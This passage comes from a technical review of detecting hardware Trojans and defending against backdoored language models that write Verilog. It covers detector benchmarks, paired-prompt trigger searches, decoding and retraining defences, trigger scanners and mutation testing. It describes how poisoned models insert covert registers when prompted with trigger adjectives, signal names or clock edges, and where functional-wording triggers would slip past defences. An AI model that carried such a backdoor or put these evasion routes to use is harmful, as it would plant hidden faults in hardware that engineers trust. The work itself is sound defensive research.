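| TrojanLoC, best version | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
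| Always answering "Trojan" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |

TrojanLoC clearly did best on this dataset, but the graph methods' results are hard to interpret. GNN4TJ's accuracy was 27%, so reversing all its answers would give 73%, which suggests a mismatch between the detector and the data. Xiao, Wang and their coauthors don't report whether they retrained it on their dataset. GNN4TJ also couldn't process 14% of the designs. TrojanSAINT needs a netlist, but 21% of the designs couldn't be synthesized into one because they were incomplete parts of larger projects. It labels individual gates, and the researchers counted a module as a Trojan if TrojanSAINT flagged even one gate, which helps explain its poor score on clean modules.

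GPT-4o found 94% of these Trojans without any training on the dataset, which also suggests that many of them were easy to spot.

TrojanLoC predicted the type of Trojan with an accuracy of 80–84%. When it classified individual lines, its best F1 scores were 0.89 for harmful lines and 0.96 for clean ones, which together imply that about a quarter of the tested lines belonged to Trojans. The score for harmful lines was about 0.81 when it classified each line without its neighbors. The payloads in RTL-Breaker are much smaller, often a single condition and assignment.

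The researchers also write that true Trojan lines consistently rank in the top 3–5% of lines by suspicion. They can't all rank that high if they make up a quarter of the code, but an engineer may need to see only one or two of them to find the rest.

### General language models as reviewers

In *TrojanWhisper* (2024 preprint; journal version in *IEEE Access*, 2026), Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues tested whether general language models could find Trojans without fine-tuning. In the preprint, they gave three models a list of suspicious patterns, such as unusual comparisons and unexpected changes to outputs, along with examples of each type of Trojan. They tested the models on 14 Trojans in a memory controller, a serial port and an encryption core. The Trojan-infected designs went online after the models' training cutoffs.

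The researchers then tested the models on versions of the same files that another language model had altered without changing the code's behavior. It had replaced meaningful signal names with arbitrary letters, added redundant logic and rearranged some of the code. The researchers counted a Trojan as found if a tested model identified its trigger or its payload.

| Model | Found, original code | False alarms | Found, altered code | False alarms |
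|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 14 | 0 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 of 14 | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 14 of 14 | 4 | 12 of 14 | 6 |

The models located the Trojan less precisely in the altered code. When GPT-4o pointed to trigger lines, it was right 98% of the time in the original code and 86% in the altered code. For payload lines, its precision fell from 32% to 20%. Gemini's precision also fell, though it still found every Trojan. This suggests that the models rely partly on names and familiar layouts, but the experiment combined all the changes, so it doesn't show how much renaming alone matters.

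With only 14 Trojans, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 80%, and a drop of two detections could be chance. More seriously, every test file contained a Trojan, so a model that always answered "Trojan" would also have scored 14 out of 14. The false alarms in the table are extra Trojans that the model reported in files that already had one, so they don't show how often it would flag a clean file.

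*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measures this for ordinary bugs. Mahmud gave 12 language models a specification and one module at a time, using a correct and a buggy version of each of 114 designs. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the 12 models rejected between 1.8% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 58.8% (GPT-4.1) of the correct modules. The models often misapplied Verilog's rules or invented requirements that weren't in the specification.

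GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to trace the circuit's behavior before giving its verdict. Asking for the reasoning after the verdict didn't help. Correct verdicts sometimes had wrong explanations. Llama 3.3 labeled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. An engineer should therefore check the fault a model describes, for example by writing a test for it.

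These results don't show how well the newer models would find Trojans. All of Mahmud's buggy modules had already failed a testbench, so their faults were probably easier to notice than a rare trigger.

### Why high scores may not carry over

Many detectors are trained and tested on Trust-Hub, which contains multiple versions of the same circuits with different Trojans. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this affects the scores. They trained detectors to label each gate in 16 netlists, based on five circuits, as normal or part of a Trojan. They changed only how they divided the gates between training and testing.

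| Gates used for testing | F1, random forest | F1, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection from all netlists | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One whole netlist, with other versions of the circuit still in training | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Every version of one circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

Both detectors use large sets of decision trees. When training excluded every version of the tested circuit, the random forest found only 39% of the Trojan gates. Among circuits with several versions, all but two of the 46,628 normal gates shared a name with a gate in another version. A random split therefore puts much of the same normal logic in both the training and test sets.

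Xiao, Xu and their team caution that five circuits are too few to estimate the effect for hardware in general. They also tested gates, not Verilog text. But the same problem could affect TrojanLoC, whose dataset has up to five versions of each module. The TrojanLoC team doesn't report keeping each module's versions on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they split the dataset at random, 99.8% of test modules from complete sets of five would have another version in training. The line-level scores are probably the most vulnerable, because a line that is unchanged across versions would appear in training up to four times with the correct label, "clean".

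Another problem is that GPT-4.1 wrote every Trojan in that dataset. People wrote most of the public code that the clean versions came from, so a detector could score well by recognizing GPT-4.1's edits, whether or not they were harmful. One test would be to have GPT-4.1 make harmless changes to the clean modules and count how many of them TrojanLoC flags. The problem matters even more for generated hardware code, where a model writes the entire module and the payload may have the same style as the code around it.

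Artificial faults can also be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud used 42 designs to compare real mistakes by language models with simple artificial ones, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models that reviewed the code missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in 9 of 504. GPT-4.1's Trojans are more elaborate than a swapped operator, so the difference could be larger or smaller for them.

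A few handwritten rules can do as well as a trained detector when the possible Trojans are known in advance. In *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) use nine rules to recognize the ten types of Trojan in a 2025 contest organized by the chip software company Cadence. They wrote the rules after studying the contest's public examples. On the hidden test designs that contained Trojans, the rules scored an average of 2.957 out of 3, better than a neural network that the researchers trained on the public examples. The hidden designs contained the same ten types, so the result gives little evidence of how well the rules would detect unfamiliar Trojans.

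The first version of *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, 2026) reported in January that detectors based on graph neural networks missed up to 83.33% of newly generated Trojans. A later version gives the maximum as 68.75%. Yet researchers still use the older tests. In July 2026, *Hybrid Structural and Semantic Analysis for RTL-Level Hardware Trojan Detection* (Dey, Mandal et al., 2026) evaluated a detector based on a language model only on Trust-Hub's encryption circuits.

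### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if Trojans are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of bad modules and 5% of good ones, and one module in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 modules, 100 are bad and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good modules. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

The same detector would look excellent on a dataset with as many Trojans as TrojanLoC's:

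| Share of modules that are bad | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |

The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows what share of generated hardware modules contain Trojans. Ordinary bugs are much more common. If a tenth of modules have bugs, about 86% of the alarms from a reviewer as accurate as the best in Mahmud's study would be correct. A language model can therefore be useful for finding ordinary bugs even if most of its Trojan alarms are false.

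Judging by its scores, TrojanLoC flags roughly 4% of clean modules. If one module in 1,000 contained a Trojan, only about 2% of TrojanLoC's alarms would be correct, even if it detected new Trojans as reliably as those in its test set.

A detector that finds 95% of bad modules can flag only about one clean module in 1,050 if half its alarms are to be real. Showing that a detector meets this standard would take a test on about 3,000 varied clean modules with no false alarms. TrojanLoC's test set has roughly 900 clean modules, and TrojanWhisper's has none.

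Checking the detector's alarms would cost more than running it. Reviewing 100,000 modules would cost about $800 at the price Faruque and colleagues paid for GPT-4o. An engineer who then spent 15 minutes on each of the 5,090 alarms would need almost 1,300 hours and would find at most 95 bad modules.

Asking the same model again is unlikely to remove many false alarms. Mahmud sampled five verdicts per module from three models. All five agreed at least 93% of the time, and taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy. If a second detector had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a module would increase the share of alarms that are real to about 27%. But two detectors trained on similar examples would probably share many mistakes.

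The alarms can still help engineers decide which modules to check first with slower methods, such as equivalence proofs. In the example, a flagged module is about 19 times as likely to be bad as an average one. A module that passes has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being bad, but only if the detector catches 95% of the Trojans it faces.

### Slow code without a trigger

TrojanLoC's dataset includes Trojans that worsen performance, and one version of the detector identified their type correctly 84% of the time. But these Trojans are extra logic that GPT-4.1 added to finished designs, and TrojanLoC describes Trojans in general as having a trigger and a payload. Yasaei and colleagues describe another Trojan that wastes power by constantly shifting data. It is also extra logic, and they had to stop Yosys from removing it.

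RTL-Breaker's slow adder has no trigger and no extra logic, because every part of it helps compute the sum. A detector could learn to recognize ripple-carry adders, but it would then flag many legitimate designs that use them. Neither TrojanLoC nor TrojanWhisper tests slow designs of this kind.

The code also may not reliably show how fast the circuit will run, because speed depends heavily on synthesis. A reviewer that knows the required clock rate could reasonably warn about a wide division done in one cycle, but an engineer would still have to measure the delay.

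## Testing the model by varying the prompt

A detector that reads one finished circuit reveals little about the model that wrote it. An engineer who can run the model many times can request the same circuit in different words and compare the results. If a particular word makes a backdoored model write harmful code, two requests that differ only in that word should produce different circuits. Several defences use the same idea, removing parts of each request or rewording it to weaken the trigger's effect.

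### Building paired prompts

A pair is two requests that require the same behavior but differ in one other respect. Pairs are easy to make if the trigger is known. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes them by deleting the trigger from each of 100 prompts, so a difference in the answers can't be due to topic or phrasing. An engineer who doesn't know the trigger has to vary every part of the request that might contain one. The table gives examples for the counter from 0 to 9.

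| What changes | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Design a tidy counter" | "Design a counter" |
| Names | The output is `count` | The output is `value` |
| Comments | The opening lines explain each port | The opening lines have no comments |
| Style | One paragraph | A table of inputs and outputs |

The engineer changes one thing in the prompt at a time and restores the original names of any renamed ports before comparing the circuits. A pair of prompts can also test a choice that changes the circuit, such as the clock edge. The two circuits should then match once the engineer inverts the clock of one.

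It is hard to change the words substantially without changing the circuit they describe. Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026), in *VeriLadder*, automate this to produce training data:

1. A language model lists the facts that an engineer would need to rebuild the circuit, such as each constant, priority and delay.
2. It rewrites the specification with other words, another sentence structure or another format.
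3. A program checks that the new version covers every fact and names every port.
4. A different model writes the circuit five times from the new version alone, and an equivalence checker compares the results with the original.

Rajabi and colleagues kept a paraphrase if at least one of the five circuits matched. For circuits with memory, they tested for a match with a bounded check of the first 20 cycles after reset, followed by three random simulations of 3,000 cycles. Of 33,317 paraphrases, 97.2% passed, although they changed a median of 81% of the tokens.

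### Which differences count as evidence

Differences in the code's text are almost worthless as evidence. Rajabi and colleagues gave the same specifications to Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B. When both models wrote circuits that matched the original, their code had a median similarity of only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The engineer has to compare the circuits' behavior using an equivalence check, their delay and area using synthesis, and their structure by tracing backward from the outputs, which can expose a covert register.

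Even a difference in behavior usually comes from an ordinary mistake rather than a backdoor. In a test on 1,460 designs, Haiku wrote a matching circuit in 93.5–94.4% of attempts, depending on the kind of paraphrase, and Qwen3-Coder did so in 69.9–72.2%. Haiku's figure is somewhat inflated because the collection contains only paraphrases from which Haiku had already built the right circuit at least once. If mistakes were independent, at least one of two answers from Qwen3-Coder would be wrong about half the time.

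Vague requests cause many more differences. Haiku rebuilt only 26.1% of the designs from their original descriptions, but 78.2% from precise versions of them. One description specifies an output of 1 when the input is a multiple of 3, but the input is four separate bits. The original code adds the bits together, while all five of Haiku's circuits treat them as one binary number. *SpecLens* (2026) uses differences in behavior among circuits written from the same specification as a sign that it is ambiguous. An engineer should resolve such ambiguities before looking for triggers.

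Comparing total scores can hide changes within pairs of original and altered prompts. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) measures how well models write assertions for a circuit after its signals are renamed. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy rose by 9.8 percentage points, but the model failed on 19.5% of the behaviors it had originally gotten right.

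For this reason, the engineer should count the pairs in which only one circuit is harmful. Suppose that in 100 pairs, only the request with the suspected word produces a harmful circuit 12 times, and only the other request does so once. If the word made no difference, each of these 13 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least this uneven in that direction would be

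$$\frac{13 + 1}{2^{13}} \approx 0.0017$$

or about 1 in 585. The evidence is stronger if the same extra logic appears each time and serves no part of the request, because ordinary mistakes tend to vary. But a word such as "protected" could be a legitimate request for extra logic, such as an access check.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an engineer generates one circuit for each of VerilogEval's 156 prompts and finds no harmful code. The formula for random tests of a circuit also gives a 95% upper bound on the share $p$ of such prompts for which the model writes harmful code:

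$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/156} \approx 1.9\%$$

The bound holds for prompts drawn the same way, provided the check would have recognized harmful code.

This bound doesn't rule out a trigger word that the test didn't include. If a word occurs in one request in 10,000, a random sample of 156 requests has a 1.5% chance of containing it, so a model that always wrote the payload in response to that word would pass 98.5% of such tests. The bound would still be correct, since the overall rate would be 0.01%, but a company whose engineers used the word every day would receive the payload every day. Generating more circuits from the same 156 prompts wouldn't help, because it adds no new words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that finding a trigger phrase by testing requires guessing it.

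Testing whether a particular word is the trigger takes little compute. If a backdoor succeeds 89% of the time, the chance that it fails in all three of three requests containing the right word is about 0.1%. Testing 10,000 words three times each requires generating 30,000 circuits. Yang and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds to generate 512 tokens with a seven-billion-parameter model on one graphics card. At that speed, generating 30,000 circuits of that length would take 12.5 hours.

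But RTL-Breaker's backdoors were tied to certain types of circuit, so the engineer would have to test each word with the right type. Trying 20 types would take more than ten days. Testing every pair of words with just one type would take about seven years. There are also practically unlimited signal names to try.

A guess at the trigger may not have to be exact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. These experiments didn't involve hardware code, and an engineer can't count on an inexact guess to activate a backdoor.

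### Semantic Consensus Decoding

Yang and colleagues make a comparison like this at every step while the model is writing. Their defence, Semantic Consensus Decoding (February 2026), assumes that triggers sit in words that don't affect the circuit's function. It works as follows:

1. A small language model reduces the request to its functional requirements. "Design an efficient 4-bit shift register with async reset" becomes "4-bit shift register with async reset".
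2. The code-writing model scores every possible next token twice, once using the full request and once using the reduced one.
3. The defence measures how much the two sets of scores differ and combines them. The larger the difference, the closer the result stays to the scores from the reduced request.
4. The model uses the combined scores to choose the next token, and the process repeats from step 2.

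Let $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{key}}$ be the scores (logits) from the full and reduced requests. The combined scores are

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i} - \ell_{\text{key},i})^2}$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\beta$ is normally 1.5. Suppose there are only four possible tokens, and the model has finished the requested logic. It can now end the module or start adding a covert register, whose first token is `(*`.

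| Next token | Full request | Reduced request | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| `endmodule` | 2 | 6 | 5.97 |
| `(*` | 6 | 1 | 1.04 |
| `assign` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `always` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores differ by −4, 5, 0 and 0, so $D = \sqrt{41/4} \approx 3.2$. The weight $e^{-1.5 \times 3.2}$ is about 0.008, so less than 1% of the difference remains. When the scores are converted to probabilities, `(*` has a 97% chance with the full request and a 0.7% chance with the combined scores. If $D$ were 0.13, as it might be for a harmless adjective, the defence would keep 82% of the difference.

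$D$ averages over the whole vocabulary, which in a real model has tens of thousands of tokens. If only the two scores above changed among 32,000, $D$ would be about 0.04 and the payload would get through. The method therefore depends on the trigger changing scores across much of the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the trigger's remaining influence, but they assume that $D$ is about as large as the shift in the harmful token's score.

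They tested the method on the three backdoored models and two benchmarks described earlier, with a trigger in every prompt. The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 2.16% on VerilogEval v2 and from about 93% to 1.39% on ResBench. The table breaks down the VerilogEval results by trigger type, averaged over the three models, and includes simpler defences.

| Defence | Odd token | Harmless-looking sentence | Adjective |
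|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| Delete the five strangest tokens | 36.3% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Translate into Chinese and back | 51.5% | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Paraphrase with GPT-5 | 12.4% | 10.0% | 49.4% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Paraphrasing often fails against the adjective trigger because GPT-5 may replace the adjective with a synonym that also activates the backdoor. Paired prompts can fail for the same reason: if both prompts activate the backdoor, both circuits contain the payload and comparing them doesn't reveal it. An engineer should therefore include pairs in which one request leaves out the descriptive words.

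The large reduction is convincing for these triggers, but some of the exact figures are not. The ResBench average uses CodeLlama's results with $\beta$ set to 2.5; with the usual 1.5, it is 2.57%. CodeLlama's defended results on VerilogEval also correspond to 132 prompts for one trigger and 84 for the other two, not 156, so its reported 8.9-point gain in pass@1 may come partly from a different selection of tasks.

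Yang and colleagues measured all the defended pass rates on prompts with triggers, so we can't tell from them how much the method lowers pass rates on ordinary requests. The reduced request may also matter more than how the scores are combined. Raising $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3, which makes the model rely much more on the reduced request, lowered average pass@1 on VerilogEval by only about one point.

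Two engineers reviewed 100 of the reduced requests and judged 80 complete. Another 17 had minor problems, and 3 had lost important requirements. Phrases such as "efficient implementation" were difficult because they can be either decoration or a real constraint. The method requires the scores of all possible tokens, so it is best suited to models that a company runs on its own machines.

### Triggers in functional wording

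The method's premise doesn't hold when RTL-Breaker's trigger is a signal name, a module name or a choice of clock edge. Yang and colleagues designed their extractor to keep timing and input/output specifications, so it should keep at least the clock edge and the signal name. The trigger would then be in both versions of the request. Both sets of scores would favor the payload, $D$ would be small, and the defence would have almost no effect.

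Yang and colleagues give three reasons why attackers would avoid functional triggers: changing a functional requirement could make the testbench fail, a suitable combination must be both rare in normal use and common enough in training, and an attacker can't control what victims request. In the first argument, they confuse the trigger with the payload, because a request for a memory that uses the falling clock edge is valid. The other two arguments are reasonable, but they show only that functional triggers are less convenient.

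The team discusses attacks adapted to its defence but reports no experiment in which the attacker put a trigger in functional wording. The closest test is an extreme version of the defence that reduces the request to the module's name and its inputs and outputs. With $\beta$ at 1.5, this cut attack success on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 92.1% to zero, but pass@1 fell from 45.9% to 17.1%. Many different circuits have the same inputs and outputs, so the reduced request often didn't specify which one the model should write.

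A trigger in a module or signal name could survive even this version, because those names remain in the reduced request. Renaming them before generation and restoring them afterward would be a more direct defence, and paired prompts could test it. Yang and colleagues call their method a first line of defence and recommend following it with simulation, formal verification and Trojan detection.

### Filtering data and rewriting requests

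SafeTune (Rezakhani and colleagues, April 2026) defends a model during both training and use. During training, it first uses a graph neural network to reject examples whose code looks like a Trojan. It also paraphrases each training request several times and keeps the version that another model scores as least suspicious. During use, a language model rewrites the user's request to remove wording that could act as a trigger.

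They tested each part separately on 125 prompts that covered five designs.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Attack success, CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtered training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewritten requests | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

Filtering the training data had almost no effect by itself. The paper doesn't report how many poisoned examples were removed, so the filter may have missed most of them, or the remaining ones may have been enough to plant the backdoor. A cruder filter can also damage the model. When Mankali and colleagues removed all comments from their training data to eliminate triggers in them, pass@1 fell by a factor of 1.62.

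Rewriting the requests accounts for nearly all of SafeTune's improvement, but its effect varied by design. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, attack success fell from 96% to 12% on the encryption circuit RSA but stayed at 80% on PIC, a small processor. Adding the filtered data raised attack success on RSA to 28%. With rewriting alone, the per-design results average about 41%, not the reported 37%. The small overall gain from adding the filter could be due to chance, since the test used 125 prompts.

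Rewriting a request can also lower the attack success rate by changing which circuit the request describes. Rezakhani and colleagues report pass rates for the models trained on filtered data, but not for circuits generated from rewritten requests. Checking each rewritten request with Rajabi's procedure would show how much of the reduction came from such changes.

### Retraining with a clean teacher

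RTLGuard (August 2026) tries to repair the model instead of the request. Rezakhani and colleagues start with a trusted model, the teacher, and train it on 5,000 clean pairs of specifications and Verilog. They then keep the teacher fixed and retrain the suspect model, the student, on clean data. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have any poisoned examples. The training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{code}} + 0.9\,L_{\text{teacher}} + 0.03\,L_{\text{internal}}$$

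The first term measures how badly the student predicts the clean code. The second measures how far its token probabilities are from the teacher's, and the third compares the two models' internal representations. Training changes only a small set of parameters added to the student, and the teacher is no longer needed afterward.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 100 test prompts from the same source as the clean training data. NAD and Selective Amnesia are earlier repair methods that the researchers adapted to Verilog.

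| Repair | Attack success | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 19.2% |
| Retraining on clean code only | 30% | 31.4% |
| Selective Amnesia | 22% | 29.5% |
| NAD | 24% | 44.2% |
| RTLGuard, 7B teacher | 16% | 45.5% |
| RTLGuard, 3B teacher | 26% | 39.1% |
| RTLGuard, 1.5B teacher | 32% | 36.4% |

Retraining on clean code alone produced most of the reduction in attack success. The best result required a clean teacher as large as the student, but a team that had such a model could use it in place of the suspect one. Small teachers are more practical. The 1.5B teacher improved pass@1 compared with clean code alone but didn't reduce attack success any further. For the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a 3B teacher reduced attack success from 94% to 18%, while retraining on clean code alone reduced it to 24%.

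The results show that a repaired model can still write Trojans fairly often. But with 100 prompts, a measured rate of 16% is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 24%, so the results don't establish that RTLGuard suppresses attacks better than NAD or Selective Amnesia.

Rezakhani and colleagues show the results for each type of Trojan in a chart, with no rates in the text.

| Type of Trojan | Before repair | After repair |
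|---|---|---|
| Changed function | Most common successful attack | Most of the remaining attacks |
| Leaked information | Less common | Sharply reduced |
| Denial of service | Less common | Sharply reduced |
| Worse performance | Less common | Sharply reduced |

The result for performance probably doesn't apply to RTL-Breaker's slow adder. RTLGuard's performance Trojans were supposed to act only under rare conditions, whereas the adder is always slow. The researchers also identified these Trojans by having a language model read the code, not by measuring delay after synthesis. To find out whether retraining removes a slow adder, they would have to compare the delays of circuits the model writes before and after retraining.

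### How studies decide that an output is malicious

The three defences have attack success rates that look comparable, but their authors didn't count successes in the same way.

| Study | What counts as a successful attack | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The code contains the known covert register | Misses other harmful code |
| Rezakhani and colleagues, RTLGuard | A language model labels the code a Trojan | Misses some Trojans and flags some clean code |
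| Rezakhani and colleagues, SafeTune | Not specified | Unknown |

A pattern match takes little compute, gives repeatable results and is unlikely to flag clean code. But a rate of zero means only that the code never matched the pattern. If a defence made the model write an altered payload, the pattern might miss it, and the defence would then look perfect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may miss unfamiliar Trojans.

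A language model can recognize more kinds of Trojan, but its false alarms put a floor under the measured rate. If it flags a share $s$ of Trojans and a share $f$ of clean circuits, and the true attack success rate is $t$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, a measured 91% corresponds to a true rate of about 95%, but a measured 16% corresponds to only 7%. Even a perfectly repaired model would score 10%. The judge's errors therefore matter most after a successful defence, when few real Trojans remain.

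Rezakhani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the judge. As a check, they ran a second judge, DeepSeek-Coder, on one repaired model and got the same attack success rate of 12%. This is reassuring, although the two judges could have flagged the same number of circuits without flagging the same ones. The researchers also inspected all the remaining circuits labeled as Trojans and a random sample of those labeled clean, and agreed with the judge more than 90% of the time. It is therefore unlikely that most of the remaining Trojan labels were wrong. But both checks cover only repaired models, and $s$ and $f$ can't be separately determined from a single agreement figure.

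The choice of judge can even change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment on getting models to answer harmful requests. Attack success was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) likewise describes researchers' warnings against comparing rates from studies that define success differently. The hardware papers used different payloads, training data and judges, so rates of about 2% for Semantic Consensus Decoding and 16% for RTLGuard don't show that the first is eight times as effective.

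### Scanning a model for its trigger

A scanner that suggests likely triggers would save engineers from testing thousands of words. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one from Microsoft that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or payload. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned examples:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's request, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different generation settings.
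2. Look for text fragments that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measure its effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model pays unusually little attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger.
4. Rank the fragments by these signs and test the best candidates.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. A single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this way, but other models needed more of the trigger.

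According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the 156 prompts. The scanner also found a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure software.

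Hardware code is probably closer to this harder task, because the circuit around a payload changes with the request. The covert register may be easier to find, since its code is nearly always the same. Triggers that depend on context or meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with that of a matched model made this text stand out, although the text would not have activated the backdoor.

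These scanning experiments didn't use Verilog, but a scanner could still give a hardware engineer a short list of words to try in paired prompts. The engineer could then use equivalence checks, structural traces and synthesis to see whether any of the words changes the circuit. RTL-Breaker's clock-edge trigger might be hard to pick out this way, because the keyword for a falling edge also appears in ordinary Verilog.

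## Checking an evaluation with planted backdoors

When an evaluation finds no harmful code, either the model wrote none or the checks missed it. The bound of 1.9% for 156 clean results, in the section on varying the prompt, assumed that the checks would recognize any harmful circuit. If they recognize only a share $d$ of harmful circuits, the bound on the share of prompts that lead to harmful code becomes roughly

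$$p \le \frac{1.9\%}{d}$$

With $d = 0.4$, this is 4.8%. With $d = 0$, as when a simulation test looks for a covert register, 156 clean results put no limit on $p$. Evaluators therefore need to measure $d$, which they can do by running the checks on circuits with known faults. They also need clean circuits as controls, because a check that rejects every circuit would catch every fault.

### Mutation testing

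Engineers already measure testbenches this way, using a technique from software called mutation testing. A program makes many copies of a correct circuit and changes one small thing in each, for example by inverting an output or deleting an assignment. These copies are mutants, and a testbench "kills" a mutant by rejecting it. The kill rate is

$$\text{kill rate} = \frac{\text{mutants that the testbench rejects}}{\text{mutants that compile}}$$

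In the counter from 0 to 9, any test that runs long enough will kill a mutant that returns to 0 after 10. But replacing `reset || last` with `reset | last` doesn't change the circuit's behavior, because both signals are one bit wide. No test can kill an equivalent mutant like this one, so including it lowers the kill rate even though the tests missed no bug.

Excluding mutants as equivalent by judgment alone is risky. Bhadra excluded 72 mutants from an audit of GateTruth's own testbenches because they seemed equivalent. When Bhadra later ran these mutants, the testbenches killed 36 of them.

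The clean control matters just as much. An earlier version of Bhadra's tool could report that a testbench had killed 11 of 11 mutants when the hidden test files were missing, because every run had failed without them. The tool now runs the correct circuit first and stops if it doesn't pass.

Bhadra then audited 46 of the 50 designs in RTLLM's second version. The median testbench killed 74.0% of its mutants. Thirteen testbenches killed all of their mutants and three killed none. The median was 61.4% for the third of designs with the most mutants, which tend to be larger, and 100% for the third with the fewest. RTLLM's tests therefore seem weakest on the larger designs, where a model has the most opportunities to make mistakes.

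### Why ordinary mutants are too easy

A mutant with an inverted output is wrong on every input, while a Trojan may be wrong on one input in four billion. A testbench can therefore kill every mutant and still have almost no chance of triggering the Trojan.

The usual way of building mutant collections also removes rare faults. *VeriBugBench* derived 19 kinds of change from bug fixes in 300 Verilog projects and used them to make 7,358 mutants of 45 designs. It kept the 2,608 that ran and changed a recorded output during simulation. The 4,750 it discarded could include broken code, equivalent mutants and real faults that the tests never triggered. This filter suits debugging research, which needs a visible failure to start from, but research on hidden behavior needs the untriggered faults.

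The same project shows how much the filter depends on the tests. GPT-4 wrote extra test inputs for each design, which raised the average share of visible faults from 36.0% to 39.5%. The original testbench for one memory wrote to and read from address zero 100 times. Inputs that covered other addresses raised the number of visible faults from 22 to 31 out of 86, so the original testbench would have filtered out the nine additional faults.

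A collection of rare faults needs a different rule for which faults to include. Its builders should include a fault if a solver finds an input that exposes it, even if ordinary tests miss it.

### Measured detection rates

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, measured both the missed faults and the false alarms of their automatic circuit check. They needed the check to be reliable because they used it to train CodeV-R1, one of the models that RTLGuard's researchers later poisoned. The check finds a circuit's inputs, clock and resets, then compares the circuit with a reference design on random inputs. For a circuit without memory, it tries 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. For one with memory, each sequence lasts 500 clock cycles.

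The program was tested on circuits with memory that were correct until DeepSeek-V3 inserted subtle errors into them. As a clean control, reference designs were compared with themselves.

| Testbench | Inserted errors caught | Correct circuits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Built by Zhu and colleagues' program | 65% | 0.3% |
| Written by DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 7.6% |

The second column of results makes the comparison convincing, because a testbench could catch more errors simply by rejecting more circuits. If some inserted errors did not change a circuit's behavior, the true detection rates would be higher than 65% and 40%.

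But DeepSeek-V3 had to make the errors subtle, not rare, so 65% is not a detection rate for Trojans. For a circuit without memory, the 100,000 random inputs have a 78% chance of including a particular 16-bit value, but only about a 1 in 43,000 chance for a particular 32-bit value. The program would miss a fault that takes more than 500 cycles after a reset to appear, no matter how many sequences it ran.

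*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that write complete testbenches. In each of 95 tasks, the agent receives a specification and can simulate the correct circuit but can't read its code. The finished testbench then runs on the correct circuit and on ten faulty versions that the agent has never seen. Experts reviewed every faulty version, and each has a legal input that makes its fault visible at an output.

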